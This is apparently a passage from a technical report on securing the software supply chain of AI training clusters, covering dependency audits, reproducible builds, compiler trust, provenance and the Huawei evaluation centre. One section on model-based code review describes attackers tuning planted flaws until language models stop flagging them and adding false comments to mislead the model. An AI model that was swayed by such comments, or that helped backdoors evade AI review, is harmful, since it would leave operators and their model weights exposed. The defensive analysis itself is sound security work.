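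*Trusting code in the wild* (2024) surveyed Rust developers and found that only 24% reviewed their dependencies. Respondents called it infeasible to review every change. The study proposes choosing which changes to read based on contributors' reputations, measured by their position in the network of collaborators. This saves time, but an attacker can gain a good reputation by stealing a trusted contributor's account or by building one over years, as the xz attacker did.

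### Mozilla's cargo-vet

Mozilla reviews the outside Rust code in its Firefox browser with a tool called cargo-vet. It was using the tool in June 2022, when Firefox depended on almost 400 outside crates, or Rust packages (Holley, 2022, *Securing our Rust supply chain with cargo-vet*). If an engineer adds a crate version without a recorded audit, Mozilla's automated checks reject the change. Firefox's repository also contains a copy of each crate's code, so builds do not download crates.

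An auditor certifies a crate against a written criterion, and Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two. A crate is "safe-to-run" if developers can run it on their own machines without surprises, such as the crate reading unrelated files or contacting untrusted servers. A "safe-to-deploy" crate must also not introduce a serious security flaw into production software that handles untrusted input.

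Neither criterion requires the auditor to follow all of a crate's logic. For "safe-to-deploy", the auditor has to understand every use of powerful functions, such as file access, and every "unsafe" block, where the compiler does not guarantee memory safety. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means an auditor could certify a numerical library that returns slightly wrong answers, which would be a serious problem for a training cluster. Projects can add stricter criteria. Chromium has one called "crypto-safe", and Google's Fuchsia operating system lets only specialist reviewers rate the risk of unsafe code.

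Auditors can certify either a whole version or the change between two versions. If one auditor has certified version 1.0 in full and others have certified the changes from 1.0 to 1.1 and from 1.1 to 1.2, cargo-vet accepts 1.2. Mozilla's *Audit Entries* tells auditors to read as much of the old version as they need, because a change can look harmless and still make the crate unsafe.

When a version has no audit, cargo-vet calculates the shortest review that would cover it. Mozilla's manual gives an example with three imaginary crates:

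| Crate | What the auditor has to read | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| foo 1.2.1 | Changes since 1.2 | 10 |
| bar 1.5 | Differences from 2.1.1, a later version that already has an audit | 253 |
| baz 1.3 | The whole crate | 2,033 |

Importing another organisation's audits can save most of this work. In a second example, Mozilla's audits reduce the review of baz to 17 lines. Mozilla's *Importing Audits* explains that if A imports B's audits and B imports C's, A does not automatically accept C's. Mozilla's configuration for Firefox imports five sets of audits, including Google's. Holley acknowledges that nobody can independently verify that an auditor did the work properly, so Mozilla has to judge whose audits to accept.

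Firefox's coverage is still incomplete. When Mozilla introduced the tool, it exempted most of the existing crates, and the current configuration lists just over 100 exemptions. Firefox had almost 400 crates in 2022, so unaudited code probably still makes up a substantial minority. Later audits can build on an exempted version, so a back door already in it could survive years of careful reviews that check only the changes. An auditor who finds a problem can record a violation, which overrides any exemption.

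Mozilla also uses "wildcard" audits, which approve everything a named person publishes in a given period. One in an older copy of Mozilla's audit file covers a crate's releases from 2019 to 2024. These audits save work on crates that Mozilla's own staff write, but someone who stole the publisher's account could publish a version that nobody had read, and cargo-vet would accept it.

An AI cluster could use the same method but could reuse few of the audits, because most of its software is written in Python, C++ and the accelerator maker's own languages. Python doesn't appear to have a shared collection of audits this large.

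### The workload

If a cluster depends on *D* outside packages, adopts *R* updates of each a year, and each update changes *L* lines, then reviewers who read *V* lines an hour need

*D* × *R* × *L* / *V* hours a year.

No good public figures exist for a typical machine learning stack, so some of the table's figures come from other software. The middle column uses the size of Firefox's Rust dependencies in 2022 and the 253-line change in Mozilla's example, rounded to 250. The 150 packages in the light column match the median number of transitive dependencies that He and colleagues counted in npm projects. The other figures are assumptions.

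| | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 150 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Updates adopted per package per year | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Lines changed per update | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Lines read per hour | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Hours per year | 75 | 3,000 | 120,000 |

If a reviewer reads for 1,600 hours a year, the middle case needs about two people and the heavy case needs 75. A second reader for every change would double these figures. The range is so wide that an operator should measure its own stack before deciding how feasible review is.

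Averages also understate the time needed to review the largest packages. If a training framework changed 200,000 lines in each of four releases a year, reading the changes would take 4,000 hours at the middle speed, more than the total for all 400 packages in that column. The formula also excludes compiled libraries, which have no source lines to read.

The operator has the most control over *R*. A cluster that updates twice a year can compare the old and new versions directly and skip code that developers added and later removed in between. But each comparison is larger, and security fixes have to wait or go through a separate review.

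### What reviewers miss

Reviewers often overlook flaws even when they read every line. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson et al., 2013), 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application. None found all the confirmed flaws, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

Flaws that somebody has tried to hide are probably harder to find. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies. None of them knew a reliable automatic way to detect malicious changes, and they regarded human review as necessary but error-prone. An attacker can split a back door across several changes that each look harmless alone, so a reviewer who sees only the latest change may miss it. Some companies at the meeting had banned binary files, which removes one hiding place, but a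 cluster that needs a compiled accelerator driver can't apply such a ban everywhere.

A code author's intent is even harder to judge. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar meeting of staff from six US government agencies. Participants suggested that the best way to write a malicious change is to copy a textbook mistake from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, because the author can then claim it was an accident. A cluster operator can reject a dangerous change without proving intent. One participant said that people are still good at recognising deliberately disguised code, so the operator can also reject such code without working out what it does.

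### Review by language models

Language models can read every changed line, so human reading speed no longer has to limit how much code gets an initial review. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), from the open-source security industry group OpenSSF, describes AI tools as not foolproof but good enough to speed up security work for understaffed projects.

*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) gives some idea of how consistent such reviews are. Its system, CRUSTIFY, uses AI agents to audit crates that connect Rust programs to libraries in other languages, looking for ways that code the compiler accepts as safe can still corrupt memory. The researchers ran 19 audits of 16 crates and one of the Linux kernel's Rust code. All but eight of the findings came with a test that reproduced the bug, and separate agents reran those tests to filter out false alarms.

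Reproducing the bugs that AI agents find does not reveal the ones they miss. When the researchers repeated audits in a controlled comparison, most of the previously undisclosed defects appeared either in only one audit or in many. A single AI audit that finds no defects is therefore weak evidence that a package is sound, and an operator should run several.

These bugs were accidental, but an attacker who plants a flaw can run the same models on it before release and rewrite it until they no longer flag it. The attacker can also add comments meant to mislead the model, such as a plausible but false explanation of why a dangerous line is harmless. Thiergart and colleagues treat content that manipulates AI models as a form of malicious code. They call robust detection of it an open research problem and consider the best current defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It is safer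 to let a model block an update or refer it to a person than to let it approve one alone.

### RAND's rules for allowed software

RAND's benchmark for SL4, its second-highest security level, requires devices with access to the weights to run only trusted applications on a strict allowlist. A new application needs a thorough security review first. RAND allows an exception where "an important business need exists". This is a large loophole, because an AI company could claim such a need for almost any part of its training software.

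The exception may exist because the rule is so hard to follow. RAND expects that popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies. Securing them or building an in-house alternative would take a great deal of work.

SL4 also requires at least 24 hours to pass between proposing and approving a change to the code that gives access to the weights. SL3 already requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, but an attacker who controls several employees' devices could propose and approve a change overnight. The delay gives other people time to see the change and block it. LiteLLM's October attacker did much the same with two engineers' tokens, and a day's delay might have let one of them notice. A day is far too short to review a large framework update, though, so the rule mainly protects against hijacked approvals.

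### Replacing the software

At SL5, RAND wants all software to come from the organisation itself or be developed or recommended by an extremely reliable and discriminating source, such as the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues take a narrower position, calling for custom development of critical components where the supply chain risk is unacceptable. They also want the organisation to keep the source code, build scripts and tests it needs to maintain those components.

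The easiest option is often to remove a dependency without replacing it. A machine that only runs a finished model doesn't need most of the features in a training framework, and removing them also removes their dependencies. The operator can also fork a package, which means copying its code and maintaining the copy internally. Vendors' later releases then no longer enter automatically, but participants in Hamer and colleagues' study warned that forks build up technical debt and become harder to merge with new versions of the original. A fork also keeps any back door that was in the code when it was copied.

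AI has made writing a new program much cheaper. If AI agents could write an 800,000-line replacement for $120,000, or 15 cents a line, a large AI company could easily afford it.

At 200 lines an hour, however, one reviewer would need 4,000 hours, or two and a half years, to read 800,000 lines. The operator might therefore own a program it had not read, written by an AI that would itself be a new supplier to worry about. If the AI translated the old program, it might copy a back door too. New code also has new bugs. RAND warns organisations at its lower security levels that writing their own authentication systems is more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them, and considers more in-house work justified only from SL3 upwards.

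Formal verification can reduce how much code people have to read. Someone states a property that the program must have, and a proof shows that it holds for every input the statement covers. A small checking program verifies the proof, so the operator doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote it. This used to take years of expert work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. Language models that can write such proofs could make verification practical for many more programs.

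A proof covers only the property someone specified. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size would not rule out a back door that copies weights into an outgoing message, because the back door can work without a memory error. To rule it out, the operator would have to prove a stronger property, such as that a function writes only the correct answer to its output. That is realistic for a program with a short, exact specification, such as one that decompresses files or loads saved weights, but much harder for a whole training framework.

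Replacement therefore looks practical for small components that handle weights directly, and for large ones mainly if the operator can do without most of their features. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the accelerator, where the organisation would run only a limited set of combined routines that it has verified cannot leak data, alone or in sequence. They note that this avoids depending on the chip maker for new security features but may make the software more complex to build. Those routines would still run on the chip maker's driver and firmware, which an outside team would struggle to rewrite without detailed knowledge of the hardware.

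## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilds

A reviewer can read every line of a new version's source code and still not know whether the vendor built its binary from that code. SolarWinds' source repository was clean, yet its build server produced a program with a back door. To catch an attack like that, somebody has to compile the same source on another machine and compare the results.

The comparison works only if honest machines produce identical files. A build is reproducible if it gives bit-for-bit the same output whenever someone compiles the same source in the same specified environment. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, write the condition as

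src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂).

If SolarWinds had compiled Orion on two separate machines and the attackers' tool had swapped the source file on only one, the two programs would have had different digests, and SolarWinds could have stopped the release before signing it. Customers could not have run this check themselves, because Orion's source code is not public.

An independent rebuild is less demanding. The operator compiles the published source on its own machines and installs the result, whether or not it matches the vendor's file.

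### Why honest builds differ

Two builds of the same source usually differ for harmless reasons, and developers have to remove these one by one.

| Cause | Example | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the build | The C macro `__DATE__` writes today's date into the program | Give all tools one fixed date, through a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
| Archive metadata | An archive stores each file's owner and time of change | Overwrite them with fixed values |
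| File order | PyTorch's build read shader files (small graphics programs) in no fixed order | Sort the list first |
| Build path | A PyTorch audio library contained the name of the directory where someone compiled it | Leave the path out, or use the same directory everywhere |
| Parallel work | Compiled files in the Guile language vary when several jobs run at once | Run one job at a time, or repair the compiler |
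| Random values | An option of the GCC compiler adds a random identifier | Turn the option off |
| Tool versions | A newer compiler generates different machine code | Record the exact versions and reinstall them |

*They don't care about this* (2026), a study of software for protected areas of processors, lists timestamps and archive metadata among the main obstacles to reproducible builds. Cascadian (2023), a bug report in *pytorch-audio*, describes the path in the audio library and includes a patch. Debian's *testing changelog* (2026) records that its PyTorch maintainers removed the random identifiers on 30 May 2026 and sorted the shader files two days later. The Guile problem was difficult enough that developers in GNU Guix's *Guix is not reproducible* considered giving up parallel compilation, even though builds would be slower without it.

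Finding the cause of a difference can take weeks. *python-pytorch is not reproducible* (Courtès, 2021) describes how two groups of build servers run by the Guix distribution compiled PyTorch 1.9 and got different digests. No one could tell from the digests alone whether the difference was an accident or an attack. The difference was in one 165-megabyte library, which was far too large for the usual comparison tool, diffoscope, to process quickly. Courtès instead compared only the readable text in the two copies and found function labels numbered in a different order. The labels came from NNPACK, a bundled library of neural network routines. After separating NNPACK, Courtès confirmed that PyTorch itself was reproducible. The cause was a Python script that kept names in a set, which has no guaranteed order. About five weeks after the first report, Courtès applied a patch that replaced the sets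 with dictionaries, which keep their order.

### Comparing several builders

The first builder records the source, the compiler and the exact version of every package present during the build. Other builders recreate that environment, compile the source and publish the digests of their results. The operator installs the vendor's file only if its digest matches theirs.

Linux distributions have automated much of the work of independent rebuilds. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) runs rebuilderd, a program that monitors a distribution's official packages and tries to reproduce each one. For the Nix package collection, Lila lets many people report their build results to a shared database, so no single organisation has to run all the builders.

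Suppose *k* builders all have to agree. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker compromises any one of them, and *s* the chance that the attacker compromises something they all share. If these events are independent, the chance that every builder produces the same malicious file is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ᵏ.

With *q* = 5%, the results are:

| Builders | Nothing shared (*s* = 0) | Shared element with *s* = 1% |
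|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

A third builder makes the attack 20 times less likely to succeed in the first column but makes little difference in the second. An operator with two or three builders gains more by protecting what they share than by adding a fourth.

Builders can easily belong to different organisations and use different hosting companies, but using different compilers is harder. Different compilers produce different machine code from the same source, so builders who want identical digests have to use the same compiler, and a back door in it would affect all their builds.

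### Thompson's compiler attack

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how bad this could be in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack he described exploits the usual practice of compiling a new version of a compiler with the old one.

Thompson changed the compiler's source so that it added a secret password to the Unix login program whenever it compiled it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he made a second change that caused the compiler to insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He compiled this version once, installed it and restored the clean source. From then on, the compiler reinserted the back door whenever someone recompiled it, although neither its source nor the login program's source contained anything suspicious.

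With such a compiler, three honest builders would produce the same compromised login program, and their digests would match. Criminals used a cruder version of this attack in 2015. App developers in China downloaded altered copies of Apple's Xcode development tools, which added malicious code, later named XcodeGhost, to the apps they compiled.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler proposed a test for Thompson's attack in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. The test needs the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s*, and a second compiler *T* from somewhere else.

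1. Compile *s* with *T*. The result, *A*₁, is a working copy of the suspect compiler. Its machine code differs from that of *A*, because *T* generated it, but it should behave as *s* prescribes.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *A*₁. Call the result *A*₂.
3. Compare *A*₂ with *A*, bit for bit.

*A*₁ and an uncompromised *A* are compiled from the same source, so they should give the same output for the same input. If *A* reproduces itself when it compiles *s*, *A*₂ should therefore be identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's back door, *A*₂ will differ from it, because *T* did not insert the back door into *A*₁.

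The test requires that *T* compile *s* correctly and have no back door aimed at *s*. *T* need not be trustworthy in any other way, so an old or obscure compiler will do. Compilation must also be deterministic, the tester must know how the original *A* was built, and the machine doing the comparison must not be compromised. If an earlier compiler produced *A*, the first step has to use that compiler's source. An operator who doubts one choice of *T* can repeat the test with others, and an attacker would then need to have compromised all of them.

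Wheeler applied the method to GCC, using Intel's compiler as *T*, so it works on a compiler of realistic size. A match shows only that *A* corresponds to *s*. If *s* itself contains a back door, *A* and *A*₂ will both contain it.

Another answer is to start without a compiler. In 2023 the Guix project began building its packages from a 357-byte program that turns hexadecimal digits into machine code and is small enough for a person to check by hand. Guix uses it to build a slightly more capable program, then a simple assembler, a small C compiler and eventually GCC, with human-readable source at each step. The process still relies on a working operating system kernel, a ready-made program to run the build, and the processor. Laurent Huberdeau's pnut, a C compiler that Reproducible Builds described in February 2026, can start from any standard Unix command shell. There are several independent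 shells, so a tester can run the process from more than one and compare the results.

### Rates in Linux distributions

Debian has gone furthest among the large distributions. Its first mass test, in September 2013, reproduced 24% of packages, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). Four months later, repairs to a few common tools had raised that to 67%. Reproducible Builds now reports 96.9% for Debian's stable version, trixie, on ordinary 64-bit processors, and 95.4% for the next version, forky. Other collections have lower rates, though some of them come from less favourable samples.

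| Collection | Share with identical results |
|---|---|
| Debian trixie | 96.9% |
| Debian forky | 95.4%, with 3.3% different and most of the rest failing to build |
| Nix | Over 90% of more than 80,000 packages |
| Arch Linux (2023) | 75.8% |
| Android apps on F-Droid, rebuilt later | 78% |
| Pure Python packages on PyPI | 15.4% or 19.1% of successful rebuilds, depending on the tool |
| Container recipes on GitHub | 2.7% of those that build, or 21.3% with changed build settings |

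The high Debian figures come from test builds under controlled conditions. They show that a package can build reproducibly, but not that the file on Debian's download server matches its source. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, checks the files that Debian distributes.

In May 2026 Debian made this stricter check compulsory. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages may not enter "testing", the version that becomes the next stable release, if the service can't reproduce them, and that packages already in testing may not become less reproducible. Debian still grants exceptions on request. A year earlier, *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025), the source of the Arch figure, noted that no large distribution enforced reproducibility. Ubuntu takes most of its source packages from Debian but compiles them itself,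 so the rule does not cover the files on an Ubuntu cluster.

F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, won't publish an app that its developers mark as reproducible if F-Droid's own build doesn't match theirs, according to Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*. They also tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once been reproducible. Reproducible Builds reported in July that 83% still built, and 94% of those gave identical files. Missing dependencies caused about three quarters of the failures. An operator who wants to check a release years later should therefore store its compiler and dependencies along with its source.

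High reproducibility rates matter because each mismatch needs an explanation. If a cluster used 1,000 packages and 3.3% of them differed, as in forky, somebody would have to investigate 33 differences, which is a lot of work but possible. If 80% differed, a malicious difference would be one of 800 to investigate.

### Python packages, PyTorch and CUDA

Python packages are closer to that second case. Dietrich and White studied up to five recent releases of each of 2,447 popular packages on PyPI. They tried to rebuild the wheels, the ready-built packages that most people install, with two tools, Macaron and OSS Rebuild. Of 10,449 releases, Macaron could rebuild 68.0% and OSS Rebuild 56.5%. At most 19.1% of those rebuilds were identical to the published wheel, so an operator could fully verify no more than about 11% of the releases with either tool.

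The tools often failed because they couldn't determine how the developers had built a release. Macaron could not identify the source repository in 42% of its failures, and OSS Rebuild could not handle LiteLLM 1.83.13 because it didn't support the project's build tool. Computing power was not the obstacle, since the whole experiment took about 24 days on one machine with a 12-core Apple processor.

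Many of the mismatches are harmless, so Dietrich and White wrote daleq4py, a program that uses explicit rules to remove known harmless differences and then compares what is left. Among rebuilds from the same source as the original, it found 60.2% of Macaron's wheels and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's equivalent to the published ones. This is weaker evidence than a matching digest, since an attacker could look for a place that the rules ignore. But people can review the rules once, which is easier than explaining thousands of differences.

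These figures leave out the packages that matter most to an AI cluster. Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 releases with compiled components, because neither tool builds them. That rules out PyTorch and every package with code for NVIDIA's CUDA system. No study appears to have measured how many CUDA wheels are reproducible, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

Reproducing the CPU version of PyTorch looks manageable, but keeping it reproducible takes ongoing work. Guix reproduced it in 2021, and Debian's maintainers found and fixed two more causes of variation in 2026. In July, Debian's tracker page for the package showed a warning that it was failing to build during reproducibility testing, and the warning was still there in late September.

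The GPU version of PyTorch is harder to reproduce. In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a user on NVIDIA's forum describes using CUDA 12.6 to compile a file containing a single constant and getting a different digest each time. The constant was in an anonymous namespace, a C++ feature that keeps a name private to one file, and NVIDIA's compiler gave it a different internal name on every run. Without the namespace, the results were identical. PyTorch's GPU code uses anonymous namespaces in many places, so a bit-for-bit comparison of the whole library would probably fail for the same reason. Reproducible Builds' *Notes for ffmpeg* also records unexplained variation in the CUDA-related files of ffmpeg, a video program.

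Even if two GPU builds matched, both would come from a compiler that outsiders can't examine. NVIDIA says in its documentation that proprietary NVIDIA compilers and an assembler translate the GPU functions. Diverse double-compiling needs the compiler's source, so operators can't use it on these tools. The open-source compiler Clang can do part of the translation, but it still passes the result to NVIDIA's closed assembler.

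Debian offers little help with this version. Launchpad's *pytorch-cuda 2.1.2+dfsg-3 source package in Ubuntu* (2024) explains that Debian keeps the CUDA package outside its main collection because the build needs non-free components. According to Debian's *pytorch-cuda*, the package dropped out of testing in November 2025 and was still at version 2.6.0 in February 2026, when PyTorch had reached 2.10.0.

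Chainguard, a commercial supplier, compiles its own PyTorch wheels. Its *This Shit is Hard* describes running PyTorch's full test suite on them, aiming to match the results of the official builds. This is a good way to find mistakes in the rebuild, but it would not reveal a dormant back door in either version, because the tests would never trigger it.

Container images are the least reproducible of all. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build images from 2,000 GitHub projects with a container recipe, and only 56% produced one. Apart from timestamps, the main causes of differences between builds were developers' own choices, such as leaving caches and logs in the image or accepting floating versions. An operator can avoid many of these differences by pinning everything in its own recipes. Verifying the packages in a vendor's image separately may be easier than reproducing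 the whole image.

### Provenance and SLSA

When nobody can reproduce a file, a signed provenance record gives some evidence of where it came from. According to PyPI, its records tie a file's digest to an identity, such as a particular GitHub Actions script. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* distinguishes records of who published a file from SLSA provenance, which links the file to a source repository and a build system.

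SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that grades how far a customer can rely on these records. Its build levels are cumulative.

| Level | Requirement | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version of the source |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changing the file after the build |
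| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the project's build scripts | Tampering by another build, and forged records |

Level 3 prohibits a build from planting files in another build's cache, which is how attackers compromised Ultralytics. A customer also has to check what the record contains. In the second attack on LiteLLM, the attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository, so accepting only records that name the official repository might have blocked that release.

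RAND asks for SLSA Level 3 at SL4 but notes that Level 3 does not cover dependencies. A framework could have a Level 3 record and still include a package that somebody compiled on an infected laptop, so the operator would have to demand a record for each dependency.

Provenance also describes only the build process. If a maintainer adds a back door to the official source, the record will still correctly list the official repository. The customer also has to trust the build service. An ordinary provenance record for SolarWinds' compromised update would have listed the correct source, even though the program didn't match it. If a rebuild on a separate machine matches the vendor's program, the customer doesn't have to trust the build service.

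Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus have proposed a way to get similar assurance without rebuilding. As Reproducible Builds describes it, they run the compiler inside a virtual machine that also outputs a cryptographic proof that the stated compiler processed the stated source. The customer can check the proof instead of trusting the build machine. The proof would not reveal a back door in the source or the compiler.

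### How xz hid its code

The xz attack shows why builders also have to agree on what counts as the source. The attacker, who had become a maintainer, put the compiled back door into the official repository inside two compressed files disguised as test data, one of them labelled as corrupt. Compression libraries need such files, and reviewers can't read them.

The code that activated the malicious test files was only in the release archive, in an altered build script. During compilation, this script unpacked the code hidden in the test files and linked it into the xz library, but only if it detected that someone was making a Debian or Red Hat-style package for 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux. On some distributions, the remote login program loads this library, so the back door let the attacker run commands there.

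Ten honest builders making Debian packages from that archive could all have produced a library with the same back door, and their matching results would have been falsely reassuring. An operator who compiled the archive without making a package would have got a clean library, but only by luck. The repository lacked the altered script, so a build from it would not have contained the working back door, although a maintainer could have added the script there too.

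Operators should therefore compare release archives with the repository. This is difficult because archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, and a version's tag may not lead to the matching commit. Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Yan Li and colleagues of 2,984 popular PyPI packages, in which the usual tag-based method appeared to work for 85%. Auditing the rest would have meant going through more than 10.3 million commits. The researchers' tool, VCAligner, matches file contents instead and reduces that number to under 65,000.

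### Plain and matched rebuilds

An operator who installs its own rebuild gets different protection from one who uses the rebuild to check the vendor's file.

| Where the attacker adds code | Operator installs its own rebuild | Operator installs only if the rebuild matches |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's build machine, or an upload with stolen credentials | Clean software, but no warning | No installation, and a warning |
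| Operator's build machine | Malware | No installation, and a warning |
| Source or release archive | Malware | Malware |
| A compiler that both use | Malware | Malware |

A plain rebuild moves the risk from the vendor's build machine to the operator's. If an attacker had a 5% chance of compromising either machine, the operator would face a 5% risk from the build, whereas a matched rebuild would cut it to 0.25%. In practice a plain rebuild is safer than this suggests, because the attacker must attack this operator specifically and the operator can keep its build machine offline. A plain rebuild would have kept out most of the poisoned AI packages of recent years. But the build machine becomes a very attractive target for anyone who wants the weights, and the operator runs a file the vendor never tested.

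When a rebuilt Python wheel doesn't match the vendor's, an operator can get some of the missing protection by running two builders of its own, under different administrators, and comparing their output. This avoids the most common obstacle, which is having to guess how the vendor's build environment was set up, because the operator knows how both of its own were. The method still needs a compiler that produces the same output each time, so an operator should test its version of NVIDIA's compiler before relying on the method for GPU code.

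## The Huawei evaluation centre: matching source code to shipped binaries

Most commercial vendors keep their source code secret, so customers cannot rebuild the programs they buy. But from 2010, Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, let British experts with high security clearances read its source code. The experts spent years trying to show that this code matched the software running in British networks.

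### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

Huawei became a prominent supplier in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network, and it later sold equipment to most of the other large operators. The government worried about relying on a Chinese company for critical infrastructure. In 2010 it agreed on safeguards with Huawei, and that November the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

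According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned the centre and paid all its costs, but the centre's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff had to be British nationals with the same clearance as intelligence officers, and some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire. The first managing director had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. The centre grew from 25 staff in 2014 to 39 at the end of 2019.

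In 2013 a parliamentary committee asked for closer supervision, and the government set up the Oversight Board in early 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The board had to judge whether the centre was independent, competent and effective, and advise the National Security Adviser on whether Britain was managing the risks from Huawei's equipment.

Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year and found no major concerns. But the centre depended on Huawei for what it tested. In 2020 the hardware arrived late for six of its nine requests, although the board was satisfied that this did not affect the centre's work.

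### Binary equivalence

The centre wanted to compile Huawei's source code in Banbury and compare the result with the file that Huawei released to operators. The board called the goal "binary equivalence". In its *Annual Report 2019*, it explained that the two files had to be equivalent but not necessarily identical. The centre could accept a difference if it could explain it.

The centre first tried to match source code to shipped binaries in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the source. The board's *Annual Report 2020* explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had extracted only the code for features that British operators had bought. A government review in 2013 nevertheless praised the centre as the best way to keep "complete access" to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it the following year. Every new package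 contained more code than the one it replaced.

Once the centre had the full source, it also found that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own files. Huawei's engineers examined four products from different product lines and found the same failure in each. The centre traced the failure to how Huawei organised its builds.

| What the centre found | How it can prevent a match |
|---|---|
| Build machines contained source code and other files left over from earlier work | The build may pick up a file that is not part of the product |
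| Some machines had several copies of the same tool | Reviewers may not know which copy compiled the product |
| Some old compilers gave varying results, or changed their output according to settings on the machine | The same source produces different programs |
| Components with the same version number had significantly different contents | The version number does not identify the source |

These faults were harder to fix than stray timestamps, because Huawei often had no reliable record of which source, tools and settings it had used for a build. GCHQ had demanded better records in 2010. The centre described many of the faults in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time.

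### The reports from 2018 to 2021

The board already knew about the missing source and the unrepeatable builds when it concluded, in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), that the centre had provided assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". It lowered its assurance a year later, in its *Annual Report 2018*. The table follows the case from that report to the board's *Annual Report 2021*. Each report covers the previous calendar year's technical work.

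| Report | Products evaluated | Builds matched | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | 1 | "Only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated all the risks |
| 2019 | 39 | No further builds fully validated | "Only limited assurance" about long-term risks |
| 2020 | 42 | 8 | "Only limited assurance" about long-term risks |
| 2021 | 24 | 8 during the year | "No overall improvement" in engineering and security quality |

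In the 2018 report, the shipped binary had been matched to source code for only one product, a piece of broadband equipment. The board expected three more products to follow by mid-2018 and the rest by mid-2020.

The programme soon fell behind. British operators could not install the matched broadband release because it needed versions of other software that their networks did not have. Huawei delivered new builds of the other three products, but the centre did not finish checking them in 2018. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ that by then led the government's technical work on Huawei, agreed with the evaluation centre that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch than to keep repairing one product at a time.

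Huawei improved the process for some products, and by the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. The NCSC accepted that the centre had inspected the code in those builds, but it doubted that the matching would last. Huawei was still treating each match as a "bespoke project" for Britain, whereas a well-run build process would have produced matches routinely.

The 2021 report again gives a figure of eight builds but doesn't make clear whether they were new. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, so the 81 evaluations in 2018 and 2019 should have covered the range about once. By that rough measure, the centre had matched about a tenth of the range by the end of 2019, and at most a fifth a year later. Huawei promised equivalence from December 2020 for every official release of its network products sold in Britain, but the 2021 report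 covers only the first month.

### Duplicated libraries and old components

The centre also compared two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station to see whether Huawei's engineering was improving. One test was how the software used OpenSSL, a common open-source encryption library that handles untrusted data from the network.

| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
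|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Smaller fragments | From 10 releases | From 10 releases |

This was a large improvement, but the later version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. When OpenSSL's developers fix a flaw, a vendor with hundreds of full and partial copies has to find every one that contains the flaw, rather than replace a single copy. Huawei's engineers had also modified many of the files.

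Huawei's coding rules required safe versions of functions that copy data in memory. These check that the data fits into the space available. The centre counted the calls in the compiled program for a circuit board that handles public traffic, and found that about 11% of direct calls to one family of copying functions used unsafe versions. For functions that copy text, the figure was about 22%. In the source code, it found definitions like this one:

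```
#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)
```

The function on the left has a safe name and takes a maximum size, `destMax`, but the compiler replaces it with the ordinary function on the right, which ignores the maximum. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. A reviewer who searched the source for unsafe calls could easily miss this. The unsafe call is visible in the compiled program, so reviewers with full source access still have good reason to examine the binary.

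Many Huawei products also ran another company's old operating system, which lost mainstream support in 2020. All its programs shared one area of memory, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in one could take over the rest. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards, and they dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, which took them out of the repair plan but did not make them safe. The remaining 25% still needed work.

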